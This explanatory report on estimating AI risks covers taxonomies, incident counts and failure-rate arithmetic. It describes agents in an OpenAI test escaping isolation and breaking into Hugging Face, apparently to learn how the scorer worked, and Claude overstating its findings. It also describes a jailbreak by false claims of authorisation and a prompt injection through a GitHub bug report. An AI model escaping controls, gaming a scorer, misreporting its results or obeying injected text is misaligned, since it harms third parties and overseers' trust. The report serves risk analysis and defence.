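In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group, which it labels GTG-1002, was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

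The operators began with a jailbreak. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences, and they presented the work as routine technical tasks. Their immediate goal was misuse enablement, and they needed only query access.

The rest of the campaign was ordinary intrusion, mostly with freely available tools, into networks that may not have contained any AI. The attack on an AI system was therefore against Anthropic, while the 30 organisations faced harm done with an AI system. An assessor at Anthropic would record a defeated safeguard, and an assessor at one of the targets would record an attempted break-in by an opponent who can work faster than before. Anyone who combines the two kinds of record could count the same campaign twice.

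Security testing is lawful work that Claude Code does for honest customers. The attackers falsely claimed to have permission for it, and a model cannot verify such a claim from the text of a conversation. Refusing all security testing would prevent this kind of misuse, but it would also deprive defenders of the tool. Anthropic's own investigators used Claude heavily to analyse the campaign.

Anthropic is the main source for this case and could observe only the use of its own models. Its figure for the AI's share of the work is based on the volume and pace of requests. It also reports that Claude slowed the operators down because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic nevertheless expected less experienced groups to attempt similar operations. Nine months later, Ahmed (2026) reported on one such amateur in *AI Let An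 Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*.

### The Cline incident

Cline is an AI coding tool that programmers install from npm, a public library of software packages. Its maintainers used an AI bot to sort bug reports filed on GitHub, which hosts the tool's code. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), a security researcher's account, explains that the bot was open to prompt injection from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report containing instructions for the bot and, through further steps, obtain the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline.

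Khan published his findings on 9 February, two days after sending the maintainers a last email, which they ignored. The maintainers removed the bot's workflow about half an hour after he published, according to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. On 17 February somebody nevertheless used a compromised publishing credential to release an altered version of Cline, as Rizwan (2026) confirmed for the company in *Post-mortem*. The altered version installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on the computers of people who updated. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of about 4,000 downloads in eight hours, but the number of people affected may be lower because one person can download a package more than once.

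Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) links the release to the flaw that Khan had found. The maintainers had already removed the bot's workflow, so the attacker had probably stolen the credential earlier. The removal closed the entry point but did not cancel a stolen credential. The timeline also lists a series of test reports that an unknown account opened and closed on 31 January. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, Cline later revoked the stolen credential and stopped using long-lived publishing credentials.

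Unlike the GTG-1002 operators, this attacker did not have to be a customer of the AI system he attacked. He entered through a bug report, which gave him resource control because the bot would read what he wrote. Only this first step, the injection, was specific to AI. He then relied on familiar weaknesses in how software projects build and publish their code, so an assessor could estimate the later branches of the event tree in the usual way. The injection mattered so much because the maintainers had given broad privileges to a bot whose job was to sort messages from strangers.

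### Why a patch often fails to stop the next attack

Researchers at the security firm Radware found that hidden instructions in an email could make ChatGPT's research agent leak the contents of an inbox. ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, responded by restricting how it could use web addresses, which the attack had used to send the data out. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) describes how one of the researchers then got data out without breaking the new restriction. He reported the variant in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December. The first patch had blocked one way to send data out, but ChatGPT could still follow instructions in an email.

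SQL injection has a better remedy because programmers can send a database its commands and its data separately, and the protection holds wherever they do so. Lilli was vulnerable because its programmers had protected one part of each request and overlooked another. Language models have no equivalent separation, so a patch usually covers only a particular wording, route or tool. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traces all four attacks to the same flaw.

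Defences against evasion have a similar history. Vassilev and colleagues describe how two researchers bypassed ten methods of detecting altered inputs and another team defeated 13 published defences. The inventors of a defence often test it against known attacks, while an adaptive attacker studies the defence and designs a new attack around it. A theorem also shows that if a model has any chance of producing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. The theorem doesn't show that anyone can find that prompt easily, which is what matters to a defender.

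Many defenders therefore try to make attacks harder. They train models on adversarial examples, teach them to give some sources of instructions priority over others, and add detectors that screen inputs and outputs. However, training on adversarial examples usually lowers accuracy on normal inputs, and an input that fools the main model may fool the detector too. Vassilev and colleagues still recommend adversarial testing, because closing the easy routes can make attacks take more effort than many attackers are willing or able to put in. Monitoring also helps. Anthropic's safeguards did not stop the GTG-1002 operators at first, but the company eventually detected their sustained activity and banned their accounts as it identified them.

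Other defenders assume that someone will eventually fool the model, so they limit what it can do then. They may give separate models different permissions, or let a model handle untrusted material only through a narrow interface. Cline's bot could have sorted bug reports without any path to the publishing credentials. The wholesaler could require a bookkeeper to phone the supplier, on a number already in its files, before it pays into a changed account. If the bookkeeper made that call every time, it would catch a substituted account number however the attacker had hidden his instructions.

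## How do existing classifications place the two sources?

The wholesaler's manager has two losses of €30,000 to enter in the company's incident log, one from the handwritten delivery slips and one from the invoice with the white text. If she takes her headings from a published classification of AI risks, the losses may fall under different headings, fall under the same one, or be spread over several, depending on what the classification sorts by first. Some classifications sort first by who caused the harm and whether they meant to, and others by how the harm came about or which specialists should deal with it. A heading helps an analyst who has to put numbers on an event tree if the cases under it call for the same kind of estimate.

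### Who caused it, and did they mean to?

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies AI systems by how they become dangerous. Its grid has two rows, for systems that become dangerous before or after deployment, and four columns for the cause: on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently, meaning through changes the system makes to itself. The "on purpose" column includes a hacker reversing a sign in the goal of a deployed medical system, so that it tries to cause cancer instead of curing it. The "by mistake" column includes a voice-controlled system mishearing an order, and the "environment" column includes a cosmic ray altering a system's memory.

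The white-text invoice fits this grid fairly well, because Yampolskiy counts feeding false information to a deployed system as a deliberate cause. The delivery slips fit badly, because the assistant had not changed before the loss and so never became dangerous in his sense. The bookkeeper gave it the wrong work, and the closest entry in the grid is a user who issues a poorly thought-through command. Yampolskiy was writing mainly about far more advanced systems, for which the main worry is a change in the system itself.

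Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, objected that the grid depends on the creators of a system sharing one intention, which they may not do when several firms' systems interact. They asked whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as one, and whether they acted deliberately. They arranged these questions in a tree, modelled on a fault tree, whose branches cover every possibility at each step. They added that covering every case doesn't make a scheme useful, since sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every case.

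One branch covers harm that has no single responsible party, such as the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. The other branches depend on what a technology's creators intended and whether the technology serves those intentions. This classification suits its subject, harm to whole societies, but it doesn't help the wholesaler much, because the assistant's makers intended the right supplier to get the money in both cases. The manager has to ask about the bookkeeper and the outsider to tell the two losses apart.

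*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents and codes risks by the entity that caused them (human, AI or other), intent and timing. A risk is intentional if it occurs due to "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", and unintentional if the outcome was unexpected. Both of the wholesaler's losses happened after deployment and began with a human action, so only the intent code separates them.

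The repository also sorts risks by type of hazard or harm, which places each source under several headings. Use beyond capabilities falls partly under "overreliance and unsafe use", which concerns people, and partly under "lack of capability or robustness", which concerns systems. Attacks on AI systems have a heading within privacy and security, while AI-assisted fraud and weapons development belong to a domain for malicious actors. If a company gave each domain to a different team, two teams would share responsibility for the delivery slips, and each might assume the other had dealt with them.

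Of the coded risks, 35% are intentional, 35% are unintentional and the rest are unclear. These figures are shares of entries in other people's lists, so they should not be used as probabilities. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, point out that equivalent ideas from different documents appear in the repository as separate entries. A danger that many writers mention therefore counts many times, even if it has never happened. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture likelihood or severity. Their work is better evidence of what published lists omit. The average document covers only 8 of their 24 subdomains, so a company that uses a single list as its checklist will probably miss several kinds of risk.

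### How did the harm come about?

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which result from widespread use across society. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which is meant for policymakers.

This scheme splits the story of the delivery slips between categories. The misreading is a malfunction, but if an employee approves the draft because of its green tick, that is overreliance, which Bengio and colleagues call automation bias and put among the systemic risks. The white-text invoice doesn't clearly fit under any heading. The section on cyberattacks covers attackers who use AI, and weaknesses in a model's safeguards come up later, under risk management. This arrangement makes sense for a government, because a defeated safeguard has not yet harmed anyone.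 In an event tree, though, a defeated safeguard is a branch that must be assigned a probability.

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, used records of real incidents to trace the "chain of harm" from the deployment of an AI system to the damage, and identified six mechanisms. Three involve intentional harm, in which developers build a system to do harm, users misuse a system built for another purpose, or attackers make a system misbehave. The other three are unintentional. They are AI failures (errors, malfunctions and biased output), failures of human oversight, and what she calls integration harm, in which a system works as intended but damages the setting around it.

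Her examples of integration harm include ShotSpotter, which detects gunfire by sound. The Chicago police introduced it in 2016, and its alerts led to about 70 dispatches a day, double the earlier number. Officers then took longer to reach people who had phoned for help, and they were less likely to make an arrest. The harm did not depend on anyone attacking the detector or using it for the wrong job, so an assessor who looked only for overreach and attacks would miss it.

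Hoffmann's boundary between misuse and attack differs from the one in NIST's taxonomy. Groups of TikTok users have mass-reported posts by minority creators so that moderation software removes the posts even if they break no rule. Hoffmann counts this as misuse, but in NIST's terms it looks like an integrity violation, because the users send false signals to make the software do what they want. Comparing the number of attacks in two collections therefore requires checking how each one classifies such cases.

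### What the incident counts can support

Hoffmann and her colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, had studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of over 1,200 incidents and near misses gathered since November 2020. They had not chosen the cases at random, and the database had since grown by more than half, so after deriving the six mechanisms, Hoffmann checked them on a random sample of 200 incidents.

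She linked 89 of the 200 incidents to AI failures, by far the most common mechanism, though an incident could count under more than one. In 48 cases she could not tell whether someone had misused an existing model or built one to do harm, because outsiders generally can't see which model is behind an incident.

Hoffmann takes the 89 as a sign that organisations keep deploying AI for purposes it cannot yet reliably serve, which would be operation beyond capabilities. But her category could also include errors on work that a system had handled well in tests, and the total doesn't show how many of the 89 involved using AI beyond its capabilities.

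The 89 make up 44.5% of the sample, with a sampling error of about 7 percentage points either way. This margin covers only the share within the database, which depends on what journalists report. Hoffmann warns that the database overrepresents events that grab attention or fit a current debate. If there were 1,000 harmful AI failures and 20 harmful attacks in a year, and journalists reported one failure in 50 and one attack in 5, the database would contain 20 failures and 4 attacks. Attacks would then look ten times as common relative to failures as they are. Attacks could also be underrepresented, since a company that loses money to an attacker may prefer to keep quiet.

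Even an unbiased sample would lack a denominator, because journalists do not report the occasions on which an assistant reads an invoice correctly. The sample could show what share of harmful events began with an AI failure, but not the number of failures per slip or per year, which the wholesaler's event tree requires.

The evidence on attacks is also limited because most of the attacks in the database were experiments that led to no real harm. Researchers showed that flaws in Tesla's driver-assistance software could make a car accelerate and swerve into oncoming traffic, and that one technique could force ChatGPT to reveal email addresses and phone numbers from its training data. Outside such experiments, the attackers were often users trying to get past a model's safeguards. Experiments can help to estimate how likely an attack is to work once somebody tries it, but not how often people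 try. Hoffmann's study also dates from October 2025, four months before someone released the altered version of Cline.

### Different disciplines and different articles of law

Galdon Clavell and colleagues developed their taxonomy at Eticas, a company that audits AI systems. They put deliberate attacks under "Security and Misuse" and unintentional failures under "Reliability", because threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. A quality engineer might count the errors in a sample of ordinary invoices, while a threat modeller works out what an attacker wants and has access to, then looks for ways to get the first by using the second. The team draws finer divisions in the same way, splitting a risk in two if auditors would need two methods to assess it and merging two risks if auditors would always test them together.

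This scheme comes closest of these to what a probabilistic assessment needs, because it groups risks by the evidence that bears on them. However, it splits operation beyond capabilities across categories. Overreliance belongs to a separate category that Eticas is developing, called "Autonomy and Agency", and AI agents have their own category.

An example from Galdon Clavell and colleagues shows why an assessor cannot use a single error rate for honest users and attackers. In published tests of GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, testers put email addresses into the model's input and then tried to make it reveal them. The model revealed none when the prompt contained no example of such a disclosure, 51% when it contained one example, and 84% when it contained three. The average, 45%, is too high for an honest user, who has no reason to include such examples, and too low for an attacker,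 who would include as many as needed. The team grades a system on its worst result, which is sensible for an audit, but a probabilistic assessment also requires an estimate of how often people use such prompts.

European law makes a similar division. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge when people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in reasonably foreseeable ways. Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires these systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It mentions poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

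The division is imperfect because Article 15 also requires resilience to ordinary errors and faults, including those that arise when people interact with a system. Galdon Clavell and colleagues cite it under both Reliability and Security and Misuse. The two articles also require different work, since a provider has to produce an estimate for foreseeable misuse but reach an "appropriate" level of protection against attacks. Galdon Clavell and colleagues note that the Act does not define how to assess that level. The provider still needs some idea of how serious the threat is, because the protections have to suit the risks.

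Providers do not have to comply with either article yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but an amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, a tool whose provider limits it to drafting supplier payments would probably not count as high-risk.

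### Four hard cases

Cases between overreach and attack test the headings better than clear cases do. The codes below follow the published definitions, but a careful reader could dispute several. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether people outside their team apply their codes consistently.

| Case | Slattery and colleagues | Hoffmann | Galdon Clavell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
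| A driver trusts driver-assistance software too much | Human–AI interaction, unintentional, after deployment | Failure of human oversight, often with an AI failure | Autonomy and Agency, with Reliability |
| A curious user jailbreaks a chatbot and wishes nobody harm | Human, intentional, after deployment | Attack on an AI system | Security and Misuse |
| A fraudster lures an assistant into a task it cannot do | Human, intentional, after deployment | Attack on an AI system, with an AI failure | Security and Misuse, with Reliability |
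| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | AI, intentional, before deployment | AI failure | Agentic AI |

Hoffmann mentions accidents with driver-assistance software under both AI failures and failures of human oversight. An analyst needs both categories, because a crash usually requires the software to fail and the driver not to step in. The two failures are not independent. US road-safety investigators found many crashes in which the software had handed control back less than a second before impact, leaving even an alert driver almost no chance to react. Tests on alert drivers with time to react would therefore greatly underestimate how often drivers fail to prevent a crash.

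Better software may also make drivers less attentive. Suppose a car needs its driver to intervene once every 10,000 kilometres, and the driver fails to do so a quarter of the time. The car then crashes once every 40,000 kilometres. If an update halves the need for intervention, but the driver becomes less attentive and fails half the time, the crash rate stays the same.

Suppose a curious user wants to see whether a chatbot will explain how to make a dangerous chemical, and she tries thirty wordings until one works. Slattery and colleagues' definition makes this intentional because she got the outcome she was after. Hoffmann places attacks under intentional harm, although nobody has been harmed in this case. The law is also unclear. As a paying customer, she is arguably not an "unauthorised third party" under Article 15, but her behaviour may count as foreseeable misuse under Article 9, because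 the definition of that term does not depend on intent.

The user's method matters more to the developer's analyst than her motive. She rewords the request after each refusal, so her thirty tries are not independent draws with the same chance of success. Her good intentions reduce the damage she is likely to do with the answer, but not the jailbreak's chance of working. If she posts the successful wording online, people with worse intentions can copy it.

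A fraudster who discovers that the wholesaler's assistant confuses near-identical names could get a firm with almost the same name as a regular supplier onto the company's register. He could then wait for the assistant to draft payments to his account for the real supplier's invoices. He hides no instructions, and every invoice is genuine.

Given such a pair of names, the chance of a mix-up is the same as before, so the wholesaler can still use its test results to estimate it, but the number of occasions for a mix-up is different. If such firms send three invoices in every 600, as in the test set, and the wholesaler handles 600 a year, it might expect about three mix-ups a year. A fraudster who imitates a supplier that invoices every week would cause about fifty, if nobody noticed. The sender of the white-text invoice influenced more of the event tree, because he also designed an input that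 made an error more likely.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Many of the agents in these tests got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". The main model involved was an unreleased research model.

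METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. Some agents joined even though they had noted in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR's investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, so the agents' motives are less certain than the break-in itself.

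Hugging Face's analysts can record the incident as an intrusion by an outsider, alongside other break-ins. For OpenAI, it was a competence-based hazard, because the agents succeeded at something nobody wanted, without any overreach by a user or attack by an outsider. The schemes also disagree about intent. The break-in was intentional under Slattery and colleagues' definition, because the agents were pursuing a goal and got an outcome they expected. Hoffmann's definition makes it an AI failure, and so unintentional, because the people who built and ran the agents did not expect it. Bengio and colleagues would presumably class it as a malfunction, but not as "loss of control", because OpenAI was able to stop the tests and their definition requires that nobody has a clear path to regaining control.

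Part of this case resembles use beyond capabilities. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident. An analyst could count how often a developer gives its agents tasks they cannot solve. The events that followed are harder to treat as a rate. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the internal service the agents had been using to communicate. According to its timeline, agents got back onto the internet by another route on the day the rebuild was completed.

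### Which distinctions change an estimate?

Intent is only a rough guide to the kind of estimate an analyst needs. Some attackers never react to defences. If a fraudster sends the same doctored invoice to thousands of companies and ignores the failures, the wholesaler can treat these invoices much like a fault that occurs at a steady rate. It can estimate how many will get through by multiplying the number it receives by the share its checks miss. The curious user and OpenAI's agents did not set out to hurt anyone, but both changed their methods when something blocked them. In such cases, a success rate measured against one defence may be out of date as soon as the developer improves that defence.

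Whether the cause is a human or an AI affects what evidence an analyst can collect, but it doesn't determine which calculation to use. OpenAI can run the same agents thousands of times under different conditions, which nobody can do with a human burglar. The results may not carry over to ordinary use, however. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment.

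Classifying risks by timing mostly sorts the list, though it affects the estimate of likelihood when harm requires separate events at different times, as with a backdoor. Hoffmann's distinction between harm by design and misuse helps a regulator decide whether to act against a developer or a user. But someone estimating how likely she is to appear in a fake sexual image needs to know how many people make such images and whom they choose, whether the tools they use were designed for this or misused. Headings for the type of harm, such as privacy or fraud, help an analyst check for omissions and describe the damage, but not estimate its likelihood.

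The wholesaler's manager can therefore use whichever published headings her insurer or auditor prefers. For the event tree, she should also record what kind of document triggered the error, whether the sender changed his approach after an earlier attempt failed, and whether a single cause made more than one of the company's checks fail.

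## How can the risk from use beyond capabilities be estimated?

Such a record would show the manager which documents cause trouble. To decide whether the trouble justifies another check, or a ban on handwriting, she also needs a yearly number of losses. When people use a system honestly but outside its validated range, an analyst can build that number from four factors:

*H* = *N* × *s* × *f* × *m*

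*H* is the number of harmful events a year. *N* is the number of tasks people give the system in a year, and *s* is the share of those tasks outside the validated range. *f* is the chance that the system fails harmfully on such a task, and *m* is the chance that every check misses that failure.

Suppose the wholesaler's assistant handles 1,000 documents a year, of which 400 are handwritten slips, so *s* is 0.4. It gets one slip in twenty wrong, so *f* is 0.05. In the event tree, the register check misses 10% of the wrong drafts and the employee stops 40% of those, so 6% of the wrong drafts get through both checks. The product is 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.06 = 1.2 losses a year, the same as in the tree. Errors on printed invoices have their own failure rate and need a separate calculation.

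The four factors are useful because they call for different evidence, which different people hold.

| Factor | Evidence that could fill it | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| *N*, tasks a year | Usage logs | Counting users instead of tasks |
| *s*, share outside the range | A random sample of logged tasks, compared with the test records | Sampling only the tasks that went wrong |
| *f*, harmful failure there | Tests on out-of-range tasks, sorted by difficulty | Borrowing the error rate from inside the range |
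| *m*, failure missed by checks | Errors planted among real work | Assuming that a reviewer who is present is paying attention |

Analysts seldom know the last three factors well. Where data are scarce, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend bands, for instance a factor of ten wide, over precise probabilities. But multiplying the factors also multiplies the widths of their bands. If the wholesaler's analyst estimates *s* at 0.1–0.5, *f* at 0.01–0.1 and *m* at 0.02–0.2, the result ranges from 0.02 to 10 losses a year, a factor of 500. The three estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are unrelated and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, a combined range with the same level of confidence as each band spans a factor of about 40. Most of that width comes from *f* and *m*, so the company should spend its next day of testing on those.

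### How much use falls outside the range?

The wholesaler can measure *s* directly by drawing 200 documents at random from the assistant's log and checking, for each one, whether the tests covered that kind of document. If 80 are handwritten, the share is 40%, with a sampling error of about ±7 percentage points.

Without logs, an analyst may turn to surveys of use. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier, and an industry report in which most legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools on the job. These surveys count people, so an associate who once asked a chatbot to shorten an email counts as much as one who drafts every brief with it. They also don't show whether anyone had tested the tools for the work. The surveys suggest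 that many lawyers could be working outside a validated range, but they don't provide a value for *s*.

Cases of harm are the other substitute, and one of the most detailed collections concerns driver-assistance software. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated Autopilot, Tesla's combination of adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, which the driver must constantly supervise. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, for example because another vehicle was at fault or the data were insufficient. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to respond to. In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions, and in 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the steering.

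NHTSA found that foreseeable misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. It concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little to keep them attentive, which left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. The crashes on slippery roads are the clearest cases of operation beyond capabilities, because Tesla's own recommendations excluded those conditions. The crashes in which drivers accidentally switched Autopilot off have more to do with confusing controls.

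Neither *s* nor even a crash rate can be calculated from these counts without knowing how far people drove with Autopilot on in each type of road condition. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the crashes outside the slippery-road group happened on dry roads. If a tenth of Autopilot driving took place on slippery roads, crashes were about four times as frequent per kilometre there as elsewhere. If three-tenths did, the same 145 crashes would mean that the two rates were about equal.

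The number of crashes is uncertain too. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that Tesla's remote data come mostly from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18% of crashes reported to the US police involve an airbag. NHTSA also used other sources, but still had to exclude 131 of the 956 crashes as indeterminate.

Tesla responded in December 2023 by recalling 2,031,220 vehicles for a software update with stronger warnings. By January 2026 it had updated 2,007,492 of them, or almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That percentage measures how many cars received the update, but NHTSA had doubts about whether the update worked. It opened a new investigation on the day it closed the first one in April 2024. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), which describes the new investigation, lists 20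 further crashes and notes that part of the update took effect only if the owner opted in, and that a driver could easily reverse it. In tests with the camera obscured, the agency could not identify any difference between when the warnings began before the update and after it, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

The monthly crash count was lower after the recall filing. The drop could be real, or it could come entirely from how the crashes were counted. The three groups grew by 216 crashes in the last year or so of the original data, or about 17 a month. In the four and a half months after the filing there were 20 crashes, or between 4 and 5 a month. The later count includes only crashes of cars that already had the update, which Tesla released in stages, and reports take time to reach the regulator. Nobody had adjusted either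 count for distance driven.

### Court filings with invented citations

Another collection concerns people who use chatbots for legal research. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 decisions in the database in December 2025. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reported 2,184 on 10 October 2026.

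The database includes only cases in which someone was caught. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) gives three reasons why it misses cases. Courts probably overlook many false citations, judges do not mention all those they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings are hard to find. Lists of published decisions also differ in how many cases they include. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found 1,058 US cases in Charlotin's database, 889 on the research service Lexis and 797 on Westlaw, another research service.

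The missing denominator is the number of filings that people prepared with AI. If Americans had filed 100,000 such documents over the same three years, the 1,058 cases would be about 1% of them, or about 0.01% if they had filed 10 million. Some of the cases also involve products sold for legal research, so those failures fall within the products' stated purpose and would not belong in *s*.

NHTSA's files record crashes in which the driver failed as the last check, so they omit the many occasions when a driver took over in time. Charlotin's database has the opposite gap, because it includes false citations that the last check, the court, caught and omits those that nobody noticed. Adding more cases of the same kind would not correct either gap. Both collections are still good evidence that people use these systems in ways their makers did not validate, and an assessor can use them to decide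 which kinds of use to look for in a random sample of logs.

### Failure rates follow a curve

To estimate *f*, the analyst needs to test the system on tasks outside the validated range. A tested task joins that range only if the system does well enough on it. The analyst should expect the failure rate to vary among tasks outside the range, because systems rarely go from perfect performance to complete failure at a single limit.

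METR's time horizons measure the length of software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's chance of success against the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. On METR's original suite of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes.

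Those two points determine the rest of the curve, because METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) function of the logarithm of task length. The odds of success are 4 to 1 at 27 minutes and 1 to 1 at 289 minutes, about 3.4 doublings longer, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds by about two-thirds.

| Time a skilled person needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
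| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |

A model with a 50% horizon of five hours fails some half-hour tasks and completes some eight-hour ones. A company that read the horizon as "can do five-hour tasks" would expect neither. On the same curve, the success rate reaches 99% only for tasks of about seven seconds. The curve's exact shape is unreliable so far from the middle, but a model with a horizon of hours can clearly still fail often on short tasks.

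Newer models have longer horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026 with a revised task suite, raised the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5 hours 20 minutes, and a correction in March lowered recent models' values by up to a fifth. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. METR gives only "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

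The wholesaler cannot use METR's percentages, because how hard a slip is to read depends on the handwriting, not on how long a person would take to process it. But it can apply the same idea by sorting its slips. Suppose 300 of the 400 are neat and the assistant gets 2% of them wrong, while 100 are scrawled and it gets 14% wrong. The assistant would then produce 6 + 14 = 20 wrong drafts a year. The average error rate of 5% is correct for this mixture but doesn't match the rate for either kind of slip.

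The unit of *f* also has to match the unit of *N*. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that look up sources before answering still gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. If a lawyer asks ten questions for one brief and errors are independent, a 17% error rate per question gives an 84% chance of at least one error per brief. An analyst who counted briefs but used the rate per question would greatly underestimate how many briefs are affected by errors.

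### Does the system recognise its limits?

If the assistant reports that it cannot read a slip and drafts nothing, the failure does no harm. This would keep *f* small even where ability is poor, so the risk depends partly on whether a system can recognise tasks that are beyond it.

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, concluded that AI models could not robustly detect inputs unlike their training data. A model trained without examples of freezing weather would be inaccurate in the cold and might give no sign of it. Models have improved much since 2023, but the problem persists in products people use. NHTSA (2026) reviewed crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system Full Self-Driving (FSD) and found that it had failed to detect common road conditions that impaired its cameras, or had not alerted the driver until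 immediately before the crash. In each of these crashes, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

These cases show that FSD's warning can fail for the same reason as its driving. If a camera is blinded, FSD may fail to detect both the car ahead and the blinding itself, so the two failures are not independent. Because the cases are all crashes, they do not show how often FSD gives a timely warning.

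Language models can also fail at correcting their own work. In a case described in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without anyone reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were absent from the decisions cited or misrepresented them. Correcting the draft was a new task with its own chance of failure, so an event tree should include another round of checks after each correction.

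The wholesaler can test for this by giving the assistant slips that no person could read and counting how often it drafts a payment anyway.

### What clean test results can show

Suppose the assistant reads *n* slips in a test without a single harmful error. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a completely clean test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible, the analyst sets this chance to 5% and solves for *p*:

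(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. This is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty sets of *n* trials would have no failures.

After 10,000 trials without a harmful failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or about one in 3,300. A developer who claims a rate of one in a million on this evidence is going 300 times below the bound, and would need about three million clean trials to bring the bound down that far. One harmful failure in the 10,000 trials would raise the bound to about 4.7/10,000.

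Bayes' theorem leads to the same conclusion. If the true failure rate is one in a million, 10,000 trials will produce no failures 99% of the time. If the rate is ten times higher, at one in 100,000, they will still produce none about 90% of the time. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely before a test with no failures would afterwards favour the lower one by only 52 to 48.

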